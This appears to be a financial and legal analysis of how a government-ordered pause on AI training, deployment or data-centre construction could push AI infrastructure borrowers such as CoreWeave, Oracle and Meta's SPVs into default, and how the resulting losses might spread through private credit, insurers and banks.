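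The reason the contracts failed would not help Meta or Oracle, because private companies have broad powers to sign contracts. It could matter to lenders who rely on a city's or public utility's promise to pay for power plants serving data centers. The case is also of little use in predicting how a court would treat a pause, because the agency stopped building over cost and demand, not because a government banned the plants, and the state supreme court did not rule on frustration of purpose.

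The delay in payment is more relevant. By late March 1983, with the lawsuits still unresolved, the agency had $38 million in its interest account and would owe bondholders $94 million on July 1. Many data-center SPVs would run short faster in a dispute. Oracle's Michigan landlord expects income only about 13% above its debt payments, so it could default while waiting for a court to confirm that Oracle owed the rent.

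Lenders to Public Power's first three plants had a stronger backer. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, was legally required to pay the debts on its share of those plants even if they never ran. Public Power borrowed nearly $6 billion for them and still had an AA rating in April 1983, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, although work on one of the plants had stopped.

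### Claims against the government

Owners and lenders who could not recover their losses from a tenant might sue the government. The takings clause of the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If the government seized AI chips and used them itself, it would almost certainly owe their owners money, but it is less clear whether it would owe them anything for ordering the chips left idle.

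The owner of a data center under an indefinite capacity shutdown would have the best takings claim. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economic use of land is generally a taking. An owner could argue that a building designed for AI chips has no other practical use. If some value remained, a court would apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Lenders could also argue that a claim on collateral is property, as the Court accepted in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960).

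The closest precedent suggests that the government would not owe compensation. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to more essential wartime work. The owners sued, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had not taken over or used the mines. A capacity shutdown would be similar. The owners also waited 16 years for the ruling, far longer than any data-center borrower could go without income.

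Other decisions would make most AI claims harder still:

- The *Lucas* opinion distinguishes land from movable goods, whose owners should expect that new rules might make them worthless. Chips, the most expensive part of a campus, are movable goods.
- In *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building was not automatically a taking. Developers would face this precedent if they challenged a temporary construction moratorium.
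- In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Court awarded the customer nothing. A landlord that lost rent because of an order against its tenant would have a similar problem.

A takings claim therefore looks weak against a training halt, a deployment ban or a temporary moratorium, which all leave owners some use of their property. The outcome is uncertain for an indefinite shutdown, though the government has the better argument under *Central Eureka*. Congress could still pay compensation that the Constitution does not require.

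Foreign investors may also be able to take a government to international arbitration under an investment treaty. These treaties can cover debt, leases and contract rights as well as ownership, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. An investor may not need to show that it lost its entire investment, because many treaties also prohibit unfair or discriminatory treatment. The most encouraging precedent for investors comes from Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants early. The Swedish company Vattenfall brought an arbitration claim and also sued in the German courts, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about 1.4 billion euros.

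Such claims would be less useful against a US pause. Many of the largest foreign investors in the United States, including those from Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, have no treaty that would allow them to bring one. CDPQ, the Canadian pension manager that lent to CoreWeave, could not bring one either, because the current North American trade agreement does not provide for arbitration between Canadian investors and the United States. Investors from Singapore or South Korea could bring claims under their countries' trade agreements with the United States.

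They would then have to show that the halt was more than ordinary regulation. When California banned a gasoline additive for environmental reasons, the Canadian company Methanex claimed $970 million under the earlier North American agreement. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2005, finding that California had acted for a public purpose and had not discriminated against foreign companies. The government could make a similar defense of a pause that applied equally to US and foreign owners, but not of one that closed only foreign-owned data centers.

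## How a halt, or the fear of one, becomes a default

A landlord can default during a halt even if its tenant keeps paying rent. If the landlord needs to borrow more, lenders who doubt its future rent may refuse.

### Lower prices, broken covenants and missed payments

When a bond's market price drops, the issuer still owes the same interest, so the loss falls on investors who sell or who must report current prices. CoreWeave, for example, sold $2.75 billion of notes in April 2026 that pay 9.75% a year. On October 14 they traded at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Investors who had paid full price were down about $520 million, but CoreWeave still owed $268 million a year in interest on the notes.

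A borrower is in payment default when it fails to pay interest or principal that is due. A borrower that has made every payment can still be in default if it breaks a covenant, which is a promise in the loan agreement, such as keeping the debt service coverage ratio above a set level. Lenders can then usually demand early repayment, though they often waive the breach in return for a fee, higher interest or more control over spending.

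The SPV in the earlier example, which borrowed $2.2 billion and collects $300 million a year in rent, shows how far apart these events can be. Suppose its loan costs 6% and it pays its lenders $227 million a year, enough to repay the loan over the 15-year lease. Its coverage ratio is then 1.32. Suppose the loan agreement also stops the SPV from paying its owners when the ratio falls below 1.2, and treats a ratio below 1.05 as a default.

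| Fall in rent | Coverage ratio | What happens below this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 9% | 1.2 | The owners receive no cash |
| About 21% | 1.05 | The lenders can demand the whole loan back |
| About 24% | 1.0 | The SPV can't make its payments in full |

Hyperion has a ratio of about 1.12 and Oracle's Michigan campus about 1.13, so both would start below the first of these levels if their agreements used the same tests. Their protection comes from tenants who have promised fixed rent.

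### From doubtful income to a stalled project

Lenders test forecasts as well as past income. CoreWeave's report for the quarter ending March 31, 2026 describes an $8.5 billion chip loan that a subsidiary can draw on until June 30, 2027 (CoreWeave, 2026). The amount it can draw depends partly on equipment costs, conditions at each project and projected debt service coverage. If a deployment ban made a customer's future payments doubtful, the subsidiary might be able to borrow less even while that customer was still paying. It had drawn only $1.3 billion by the end of March.

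Delays can also bring repayments forward. If a data center has not met its delivery requirements by a specified date, the subsidiary may have to start repaying principal each month. A construction moratorium could therefore leave the subsidiary repaying a loan for equipment that has not earned any revenue.

The subsidiary must keep enough cash to cover about three months of debt payments and operating expenses. That would be enough for an interruption like the one that took Anthropic's models offline for less than three weeks in June, but not for a year without income. CoreWeave's lenders have only limited claims on the parent company under this loan.

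Rating agencies can lower a borrower's rating or outlook even if it has not missed a payment, and a downgrade can further reduce the number of willing lenders. Many insurers and bond funds limit how much debt they hold below investment grade, and Oracle is one step above that line. A downgrade would make it harder for Oracle to borrow just when it needed money to replace lost customer income, and it would still owe the same rent. An SPV's rating can fall with its tenant's. Schmedders writes that S&P's negative outlook on Meta and Hyperion's debt also covers Sopaipilla, an SPV that raised about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso.

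### Why unfinished projects and short loans fail first

Fear of a halt can lower the price of Hyperion's bonds, but it can't raise the interest on them or stop construction, because Beignet, the project's borrower, has already borrowed all the money at a fixed rate and has until 2049 to repay it. Other projects are often more exposed because they need further loan instalments to finish building, or a new lender to help them repay a short-term loan.

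Lenders may keep funding a half-built project to limit their losses. Suppose the SPV has drawn $1.2 billion of its loan and needs the other $1 billion to finish. The lenders could sell the unfinished building for $500 million and lose $700 million. If the finished building would sell for $2.1 billion, providing the last $1 billion would reduce their loss to $100 million. Finishing makes sense as long as the completed building would be worth more than $1.5 billion.

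Under a training halt, the lenders can still choose whether to finish the building, but a construction moratorium would prevent them from finishing it however much it would be worth. A long halt to all AI work could also push the finished building's value below $1.5 billion, and the lenders would then stop paying for construction even if it were still legal.

James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said in October that investors would still finance projects further from completion but were "demanding more compensation for it". Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes the remark from a Reuters report.

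Short loans are common in AI finance, and CoreWeave publishes an unusually detailed schedule. These are the principal payments it owed on its debt at the end of March 2026:

| Year due | Principal |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | $6.1 billion |
| 2027 | $5.7 billion |
| 2028 | $3.8 billion |
| 2029 | $2.9 billion |
| 2030 | $2.3 billion |
| Later | $4.4 billion |

Almost half of CoreWeave's $25.1 billion of debt was due by the end of 2027. CoreWeave doesn't have to refinance all of that, because its large unsecured notes mature in 2030 or later. Most of the earlier payments are instalments on chip loans and equipment financing, which customers' payments are supposed to cover. CoreWeave would have to refinance these instalments only if customers stopped paying or it spent their payments on expansion.

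The schedule is already out of date. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that CoreWeave's debt had grown to about $46.9 billion by the end of September. The company also expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2026, about three times its expected revenue. It therefore most urgently needs money for new projects, which a frightened lender can refuse immediately.

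### A sound building that can't renew its loan

Suppose the SPV's building opens, its tenant pays on time, and the loan matures after five years. The SPV still owes $1.67 billion of the original $2.2 billion. The lease has ten years left at $300 million a year, and a new lender would want to be repaid by the time the lease ends. If this lender also requires a coverage ratio of 1.2, the SPV can spend at most $250 million a year on debt payments.

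| New interest rate | Annual payment on $1.67 billion | Coverage ratio | Most the new lender would provide | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $227 million | 1.32 | $1.84 billion | None |
| 9% | $260 million | 1.15 | $1.60 billion | $0.06 billion |
| 12% | $295 million | 1.02 | $1.41 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 15% | $332 million | 0.90 | $1.25 billion | $0.41 billion |

At 6% interest, the SPV refinances easily. At 12%, the rent would still just cover the payments, but the new lender would lend about $250 million less than the SPV needed to repay the old loan. The owners would have to supply that money, which is more than 60% of the $400 million they originally invested. If they couldn't or wouldn't, the SPV would default when the old loan matured, even though its tenant had never missed a rent payment.

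The old lenders might not lose anything. A buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $1.7 billion for the ten years of rent, even if the building were worthless afterwards. That would repay the loan and leave the owners with very little. A buyer who wanted 15% would pay only about $1.5 billion, so the lenders could lose money too.

The old lenders could extend the loan instead of forcing a sale. If they kept the rate at 6%, the rent would repay them in full over ten years. They are more likely to agree if they can wait for their money. An investment fund that has to repay its own investors might insist on a sale.

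### Pricing a pause before it begins

Lenders charge for losses that might happen. If they expect to lose 30% of a loan in a pause and think there is a 10% chance of one each year, they need roughly 3 percentage points of extra interest to break even. At a 20% annual chance, they need roughly 6 points. In the example, the first charge would raise the SPV's rate from 6% to 9%, and its owners would need to come up with about $60 million when the loan matured. The second would raise the rate to 12% and the amount to about $250 million.

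A 20% annual chance of a damaging pause amounts to about a two-in-three chance over five years, so lenders would have to think such a pause was more likely than not. But a smaller fear could be enough, because lenders would probably demand more than their expected loss when a pause would hurt many of their AI loans at once. Borrowers with less income to spare would also run into trouble at lower interest rates.

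Short loans make the problem worse because each lender relies on the next one for repayment. A lender may expect no pause during the five years of a loan and still refuse to make it, if it thinks later lenders will fear one. The borrower would then be unable to refinance and so unable to repay.

Investors can also hold back because they expect prices to fall. In October, the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026) reported that John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management had asked why anyone would rush to buy debt likely to trade below its issue price soon afterwards, even if it offered a good long-term return. If most investors wait, a borrower may have to offer a much higher interest rate than any of them thinks the long-term risk requires.

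Fear of a construction moratorium could make lenders avoid unfinished data centers but offer better terms on finished ones, since a shortage would raise their value, while fear of a shutdown of existing capacity would hurt both.

No government has yet threatened a broad halt with a firm starting date, so there is little direct evidence of lenders pricing one in. The closest evidence is how they respond to construction delays. JRJ reports that one hedge fund rejected a data-center deal because a party to the contract could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer at a large firm had seen computing customers win similar rights for delays of more than 180 days. Investors grew more worried about these clauses after Oracle asked to postpone payments on Project Jupiter. Lenders therefore have reason to avoid projects with these clauses as soon as a long moratorium looks likely.

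### The autumn 2026 sell-off

The first parts of this sequence happened in autumn 2026 without any order to stop AI work. Shares in AI companies fell worldwide on October 7, and the following week CoreWeave's debt became a focus of concern. On October 15 the yield on its April notes passed 16%, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn by holding it until it matures, if the issuer makes every payment. The notes recovered briefly, but on October 20 they fell to about 79 cents on the dollar.

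Credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, also became much more expensive. At a price of 13.14%, an investor pays $1.314 million a year to insure $10 million of debt.

| Measure | Earlier level | Level in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave default insurance | 5.47% at the end of June | 13.14% on November 25 |
| Oracle default insurance | About 2.2% in late August | 3.77% on November 25 |
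| Yield on the top-rated data-center bonds | Less than 5% early in the year | Nearly 7% in October |
| Average yield on investment-grade technology bonds | About 4.6% a year before | About 6% in late October |

*The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) gives the November prices of default insurance for both companies, with SpaceX at 2.96%. These prices were typical of borrowers rated well below investment grade, although both companies still had investment-grade ratings. The price of insurance against a Broadcom default also rose sharply, according to JRJ. This matters because Broadcom guarantees most of the debt on Anthropic's chips.

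Traders convert these prices into default probabilities with a simple formula:

Chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e<sup>−5s/(1−R)</sup>

Here *s* is the annual price of the insurance, and *R* is the share of their money that creditors would recover after a default. With the usual assumption of 40% recovery, CoreWeave's price of 13.14% implies about a 67% chance of default, close to the 68% that Duprey reports, and Oracle's price implies about 27%. If creditors expected to recover nothing from CoreWeave, the same 13.14% would imply only about a 48% chance.

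These numbers probably overstate the chance of default. Sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk, and banks may pay a high price because they need to offset loans they have already made. The sharp rise is better evidence than the exact percentages that investors had become more worried.

Weaker borrowers had to pay far more to borrow. By late October, at least 18 data-center financings in the junk-bond and leveraged-loan markets, which serve companies rated below investment grade, had yields of 10% or more. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a larger discount and more interest on a $5 billion loan for the neocloud Volta, which raised the loan's yield above 11%. David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial company Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many AI companies had borrowed for short periods and could not refinance that debt at 15%.

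Some lenders also ran short of room for new loans. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was close to its limit and could need five months to sell loans or pass on their risk. Some insurers that usually take on some of this risk had reached their own limits months earlier. A financially sound developer could be turned away because its lender already held too much AI debt.

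Pimco, one of the largest bond investors, reduced its exposure before prices fell further. It had put about $18 billion into Hyperion's debt and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data center. By late October it had cut both positions by about half, which suggests it sold around $14 billion. According to Schmedders, Pimco made a profit on the sales. Other investors were therefore still willing to buy at good prices, though Pimco wanted less of its money in the two projects.

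Falling share prices made it more expensive to replace debt with equity. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of stock-market value between June and mid-November. Oracle's shares fell about 26% in the month to late November. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) describes how the South Korean neocloud Elice lost more than 32% of its value on its first day of trading, and how the Australian neocloud Firmus abandoned its share sale within three days of starting to market it.

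### What borrowers could still raise

CoreWeave's chip loans held up much better than its unsecured notes. On October 22, when the notes were only slightly above their lows, traders valued three of its chip loans at about 98 to 99.5 cents on the dollar. The $2.6 billion loan from August had lost about three cents since the start of the month. Investors seem to have worried more about the parent company's heavy borrowing than about whether its customers would pay.

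CoreWeave changed how it raised money. In November it said it would not sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 if yields stayed where they were. It planned a new loan backed by customer contracts, and early talks suggested a yield of 7% to 7.5%. It also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and had set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Burns that selling shares or convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) was the natural choice once ordinary debt became so expensive. CoreWeave had raised $4.2 billion from convertible notes in September, before the worst of the sell-off.

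Hyperscalers could still borrow on a very large scale, though they paid more than they would have a year earlier. Technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone, and they raised $50 billion in one week in early November, during the sell-off.

The wider junk-bond market was calmer too. On October 13, the average junk bond yielded 3.16 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, while bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, yielded 12.67 points more, up from 9.04 in early May. MarketWatch describes a much smaller increase for better-rated junk bonds. Investors were demanding much higher yields from the weakest borrowers but were still willing to lend to risky companies in general.

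### Whether any large borrower defaulted

On October 15, Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) reported that none of the companies whose debt had recently become more expensive to insure had defaulted or signaled that they might. Later accounts show no sign of change. On November 28, Duprey still discussed default at Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave as a possibility, and on December 3, Schmedders wrote about borrowers who might struggle later. Very likely, then, no major AI borrower had missed a debt payment by early December 2026. Smaller neoclouds and private SPVs are harder to judge because they can renegotiate loans without announcing it.

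The closest thing to a default was Oracle's attempt to delay payments on Project Jupiter, but that dispute is about whether Oracle must pay on time for an unfinished campus.

Fear of a legal halt may have contributed to the sell-off, since Florida and eight other states had recently asked courts to restrict OpenAI. But the investors quoted by MarketWatch and JRJ talked about other problems, including heavy borrowing, construction delays and customers' rights to leave. Interest rates were also rising across the economy, so part of the increase in AI borrowing costs would have happened without any new doubts about AI. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate in September for the first time since 2023, and the 10-year Treasury yield reached about 5.19% on October 14.

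CoreWeave's customers also kept buying throughout. Its third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier, and its contracted future revenue rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September. Those contracts helped keep its chip loans close to full value. A deployment ban could leave customers unable to pay, and a capacity shutdown could excuse them from paying, so either could make the loans lose much more value.

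CoreWeave did not have to refinance its large unsecured notes during the sell-off, so it could wait for yields to fall. If a pause lasted until those notes came due, CoreWeave would have to repay them from its own cash, sell shares or borrow again at whatever rate lenders offered.

A construction moratorium would sharply cut how much more AI companies need to borrow, which could also ease one of the investor worries behind the sell-off. CoreWeave could cancel or postpone much of its planned spending if its suppliers agreed, but the moratorium would also delay some of the company's income.

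## Who would bear the losses, and whether they would spread

A pause could cost investors trillions of dollars without causing a credit crisis. Most of the loss would be in share value, and a fall in a company's share price does not itself reduce the income it uses to pay its debts. Losses or funding trouble can also spread from the first borrowers to others, including sound ones. This contagion becomes a credit crisis only when lenders withdraw so widely that sound borrowers outside AI cannot get funding.

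If a pension plan loses $1 billion in a fund that lent to a half-built data center, the loss may stop there. But if the fund also owed money to a bank, and the bank reacts by lending less to other funds, a food manufacturer with no connection to AI might be unable to renew its loan from one of them. That would be contagion, but a credit crisis would require similar refusals across much of the economy.

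### Why the telecoms bust stayed contained and the housing bust did not

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. The Nasdaq index then lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and large borrowers such as WorldCom went bankrupt. Shareholders and bondholders lost a great deal, but the US banking system stayed sound. Hepp notes in Chicago Booth that the networks became indispensable, even though many of their first owners' capital structures did not survive.

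The 2008 crisis also began with overbuilding, but in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) argues that falling house prices alone would have caused only a sharp drop in homebuilding. The crisis came from the securities that banks made from mortgages. Investors believed these were completely safe and used them as collateral for overnight loans. When the securities lost value, the firms that held them had very little of their own money to absorb the loss, and their lenders could refuse to renew the loans the next morning.

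The amount of borrowing determines how large a loss a firm can survive:

| Borrower | Debt for each $1 of owners' money | Fall in asset value that wipes out the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Firms holding mortgage securities before 2008 | $29 to $39 | About 3% |
| Hyperion's SPV | About $9 | About 10% |
| Large business development companies in 2026 | About $1 | About 50% |

Business development companies are US investment funds that make many private credit loans. Furman finds them much safer than the firms of 2007 because they borrow less and their debts fall due at about the same time as their loans. He likens the AI buildout to the homebuilding of the 2000s rather than to that decade's mortgage securities.

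His comparison can understate the risk, because a fund that borrows little may lend to a project that borrows a lot. Suppose a campus worth $100 million has $90 million of debt, and its value falls by 30%. If the lenders sold it, they would lose $20 million, or 22% of their loan. A fund that had borrowed half the money for its share of the loan would lose 44% of its investors' stake. *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area financial stability* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, European Central Bank (ECB), 2026) also notes that private credit funds generally have low leverage on average, but that it comes on top of leverage at the companies that borrow from them and at the investors behind them.

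Banks and households are stronger than before the 2008 financial crisis. Furman puts US household debt at 66% of GDP, down from a peak of about 98%, and large banks' capital at about 13%. But business debt, uninsured bank deposits and stock prices are higher than in 2007. The US stock market is worth 286% of GDP, so a fall in AI shares would reduce household wealth more than it once would have.

AI debt is also smaller relative to the economy than risky mortgages were. Subprime mortgages totaled $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9% of US GDP, according to Cera and colleagues. The $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion that AI borrowers owed in 2026 is about 4% of GDP. But the total is growing quickly, and Furman says the risks are growing with it. The five biggest AI spenders put about half of their operating cash flow into capital spending in 2024 and 95% over the four quarters before he wrote. New borrowing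 paid for about 9% of that spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

### Who holds AI debt

Losses would fall unevenly because some investors agreed to be repaid last in return for higher interest. Hepp's analysis shows roughly who holds which investments.

| Holder | What it mainly holds | Expected loss in a severe downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit funds and specialized AI credit funds | Junior loans and other first-loss positions | Highest |
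| Insurers owned by private equity firms | Stakes in the same kinds of private debt | High |
| Traditional insurers and pension funds | Hyperscalers' bonds and senior asset-backed securities | Low if they can wait, though market prices could fall sharply |
| Banks | Senior project loans and other secured loans | Low, because other investors lose first |

A private credit fund mostly invests other people's money, so its losses would pass to the pension plans and university endowments that supplied the money. A pension plan can therefore hold a safe Meta bond directly and a risky data-center loan through a fund. Individuals who own shares in business development companies would bear a smaller part of the losses.

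According to Lichtenberg, the Federal Reserve's November report describes similar holders of the riskier parts of developers' debt: high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles.

Public funds also hold some of it, usually in small amounts. In August 2026, according to Schmedders, one Fidelity fund that specializes in convertible securities had just over 1.6% of its portfolio in CoreWeave bonds, or about $40 million at face value. If CoreWeave defaulted and bondholders recovered 40%, the fund would lose about 1% of its value, which would not endanger it.

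How much banks hold is less clear. The Fed found that the largest US bank holding companies had nearly $1 trillion of exposure to a broad group that includes large technology firms, data-center developers, AI-related SPVs, private credit funds and electric utilities. Much of that exposure would be safe in a pause, because utilities could still sell power to households and Microsoft could still sell software.

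Van Nieuwerburgh said on a Brookings podcast that AI financing structures held about $1.4 trillion in debt, with the banks' share at $700 billion to $800 billion, according to Xu Chao's article *史上最大投资潮* for a Chinese financial news site. The banks' share alone is more than the $545 billion that Hepp's inventory lists for everything except the hyperscalers' bonds, so the two economists must be counting different things. Van Nieuwerburgh also said it was too early to call AI debt a systemic risk, and that existing disclosures do not show whether losses would return to the banks.

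If Hepp is right about the banks' share, his conclusion that they would lose little depends heavily on banks being repaid first. Senior lenders are well protected when a project has 30% equity, but in a project like Hyperion, with only 10% equity and no junior debt beneath them, they rely mainly on the tenant for repayment.

### Shared tenants

Two data centers can have different owners, lenders and locations and still depend on the same company for rent. Blue Owl's funds own most of Hyperion and BlackRock's funds own most of Meta's El Paso campus, but the SPVs that borrowed for the two projects, Beignet and Sopaipilla, both rely on rent from Meta.

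S&P therefore extended its negative outlook on Meta, a warning that it might later lower the company's rating, to both SPVs' debt, although Meta had not missed a payment. An investor who had bought both bonds to spread risk would have seen both outlooks worsen on the same news.

Suppose a fund makes ten equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year. If the loans depend on ten unrelated tenants, the chance that half or more default in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If they all depend on one tenant, the chance that all ten default is 1 in 20. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the fund is far more likely to fail if its loans share a tenant.

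Investors can easily miss the risk because they sort their holdings by type. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread across companies*, suggests that lenders trace who makes each payment and which guarantees cover it, since loans to many project companies may rely on a few customers. Hepp gives the example of an institution that owns a hyperscaler's shares, an infrastructure fund, a private credit fund and an insurer's securities, all of which could lose value if demand for AI computing fell.

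A tenant can cause losses for investors without defaulting. Schmedders argues that if Meta cut its spending plans during a training halt, investors might mark down several projects at once and lenders might become less willing to finance new ones. This effect would stay largely within AI, however, because a shared tenant links data centers to each other and not to businesses in other industries, such as a food manufacturer.

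### Forced sales

An investor who has borrowed to buy bonds may have to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of data-center bonds and has borrowed $50 million to buy them, and its lender requires the debt to be no more than half the bonds' value. If the bonds lose 20%, they are worth $80 million and the fund can owe only $40 million. To get back within the limit, it has to sell a quarter of its bonds, for $20 million, and use the money to repay debt. Those sales can push the price down again and force other funds to sell.

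Hepp expects loans secured on shares to react fastest, because their lenders check the value of the collateral often. Loans secured on chips would come next, as lenders revalued the equipment and lent less against it. A project loan would be affected only when the tenant's finances weakened, the borrower broke a covenant or the loan came due.

His working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), describes a possible feedback loop. Long contracts to buy computing raise the value of AI companies, higher values let them borrow more, and the borrowing pays for more capacity. If investors start to doubt the contracts, the loop reverses. A halt could cause such doubts even if courts later upheld every contract.

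Forced sales can also spread losses beyond AI, because a fund under pressure sells whatever it can. *美联储重磅报告* (Fan Zhijing, 2026) cites the Federal Reserve's report that hedge funds' leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013 and was concentrated in a few funds. Those funds use borrowed money to trade Treasury bonds, interest-rate derivatives and shares. A fund that lost heavily on Nvidia shares might sell Treasury bonds to raise cash, which would push up interest rates for borrowers with no connection to AI.

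Forced sales are a greater danger in the stock market than in the market for data-center loans. Private loans rarely trade, so their owners have few prices to react to and few buyers to sell to. A halt that cut the value of AI shares by trillions of dollars could force investors to sell within days, even if data-center borrowers were making all their loan payments.

### Withdrawals from funds

Some private credit funds let investors take money out every few months, although the loans they hold may run for years. If many investors want to withdraw at once, the fund can use its cash, borrow, sell loans or limit withdrawals. Traditional private credit funds avoid this problem because investors cannot withdraw until the fund winds down.

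Business development companies received large withdrawal requests from the start of 2026, according to Cera and colleagues. Some met the requests in full, while others limited withdrawals as their contracts allowed. According to Fan, the Fed reported in November that these companies were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than coming in.

Suppose a $10 billion fund allows withdrawals of 5% a quarter, and investors ask for $1.5 billion. The fund pays out $500 million, and each investor gets a third of what they asked for. The limit means the fund doesn't have to sell loans quickly at whatever price it can get. But it also gives investors a reason to ask early and to ask for more than they need, and it can deter new investors whose money would have financed new loans.

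A fund that lost investors over its data-center loans would have less to lend to all its borrowers. Most private credit borrowers are mid-sized companies in ordinary industries, such as dental chains and machinery makers. This is one of the more plausible ways an AI halt could hurt companies outside AI. The effect would be gradual, because the loans mature over several years, and those companies could try to borrow from banks instead.

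Investors had a different reason for the withdrawals of early 2026: they feared that AI would ruin the software companies that had borrowed from private credit funds. Hepp puts those loans at more than $500 billion by the end of 2025. A lasting training halt could therefore help the same funds by reducing the threat to their software borrowers. A 4% recovery in the value of the software loans would offset a $20 billion loss, which is 10% of the roughly $200 billion of private credit in Hepp's AI inventory.

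Only funds that had already marked down their software loans would benefit from that offset, since a loan is rarely worth much more than its face value. The gains might also go to different funds than the losses. A deployment ban could hurt software companies that build their products on the banned models. Still, estimates of what a pause would cost private credit should include its software loans as well as its data centers.

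### Bank credit lines to private lenders

Banks lend to private credit funds, to the investors in those funds and to the companies the funds finance. A bank can lose money on all three kinds of loan at once. More often, it would respond to trouble by refusing to renew a fund's credit line, and the fund would then have to stop lending or sell assets.

Euro area banks have little exposure to private credit. Cera and colleagues put it at €62.5 billion worldwide, or 2.5% of the banks' total equity, so the banks could survive losing all of it. The figure comes from supervisory data on 12 banks in the Financial Stability Board's *Report on vulnerabilities in private credit*. It counts only money that funds had already drawn in 2024, and funds short of cash would probably draw more.

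US banks have much more exposure, close to $1 trillion, though that figure covers more than private credit. If the banks held 13% capital against it, in line with their overall ratio, losses of about $130 billion would use up that capital, though they would still have the capital behind their other business. Losses of 13% are very unlikely on senior loans to technology giants and utilities.

A bank can cut lending long before it runs short of capital. Most banks limit how much they lend to one industry, and at least one large European bank had nearly reached its limit for AI by autumn 2026. If a halt led companies to draw on their credit lines while banks were trying to reduce AI lending, banks might make room by lending less to all kinds of private credit funds.

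Two companies outside AI defaulted in autumn 2025. First Brands made car parts, and Tricolor lent money to car buyers with poor credit. Cera and colleagues use the cases to illustrate how weak lending standards and a lack of information can help losses on private loans spread between parts of the financial industry. They add that fraud may have played a part, and neither default caused a credit crisis.

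### The payment network in "Clouds of Credit"

*Clouds of Credit* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Su, 2026), a working paper published on November 16, studies how trouble at one AI company would spread to the others. It maps the financing obligations outstanding in mid-2026 among firms whose contracts tie their payments together. A lender to an SPV in this network depends on the tenant and on the tenant's customers.

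Nordqvist cites a finding that existing exposures have substantial equity cushions behind them. Hyperion's owners supplied only about 10% of the money, but this is consistent with the finding if much of the cushion belongs to large companies such as Meta, whose shareholders would lose money before its landlords did. The cushion would then offer no more protection than those companies' promises to their SPVs.

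Van Nieuwerburgh and Su also modeled a larger buildout and estimated that debt would pay for nearly 60% of the expansion. That much debt would leave the industry with a thinner cushion against losses than it has today. If debt paid for the same share of the $10.3 trillion buildout that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for 2025–2032, companies would borrow about $6 trillion. They would repay some of it along the way, but the amount outstanding could still be several times what it was in 2026.

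The economists then simulated a period of low productivity in the expanded industry, once with payment spillovers among key firms and once without. When trouble at one firm did not reduce what it paid the others, private losses were roughly 30% lower.

Spillovers accounted for $30 of every $100 lost, so they raised losses by about 43% over the $70 that would have been lost without them. That is a serious increase, but investors would lose money mainly because AI earned less than they had expected, and to a lesser extent because one company's failure damaged another.

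The result covers spillovers through payments among AI companies. It does not cover other kinds, such as a rise in interest rates after hedge funds sell Treasury bonds, or a bank's decision to stop lending to private credit funds. The 30% figure is therefore better evidence about contagion within AI than about the risk of a wider credit crisis. The scenario also includes no probability that low productivity will occur.

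### Hepp's stress test

Hepp tested today's financing rather than a future expansion. In his scenario, a severe reassessment of AI debt cuts the value of AI-linked shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Lenders permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion, about 1% of what shareholders lose. He presents the share losses as an illustration, not a forecast.

The gap is so wide because shareholders are paid last and most AI companies' debt is small compared with their market value. A hyperscaler whose shares fell by half could still pay its bondholders. Hepp expects strong companies to pay higher interest on new borrowing and defaults to occur mostly among weaker ones.

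Hepp's estimate equals 6% to 13% of the roughly $1.07 trillion of debt in his inventory. If the hyperscalers' bonds lost nothing, it would equal 11% to 26% of the remaining $545 billion. The ECB economists assumed similarly severe losses for software, the worst-hit industry in their scenario. In it, 30% of software loans default and lenders lose 80% of each, for a total loss of 24%. Applying that rate to the $545 billion gives about $131 billion, close to the top of Hepp's range. This shows only that his upper figure is about as harsh as a central bank's severe scenario for another industry.

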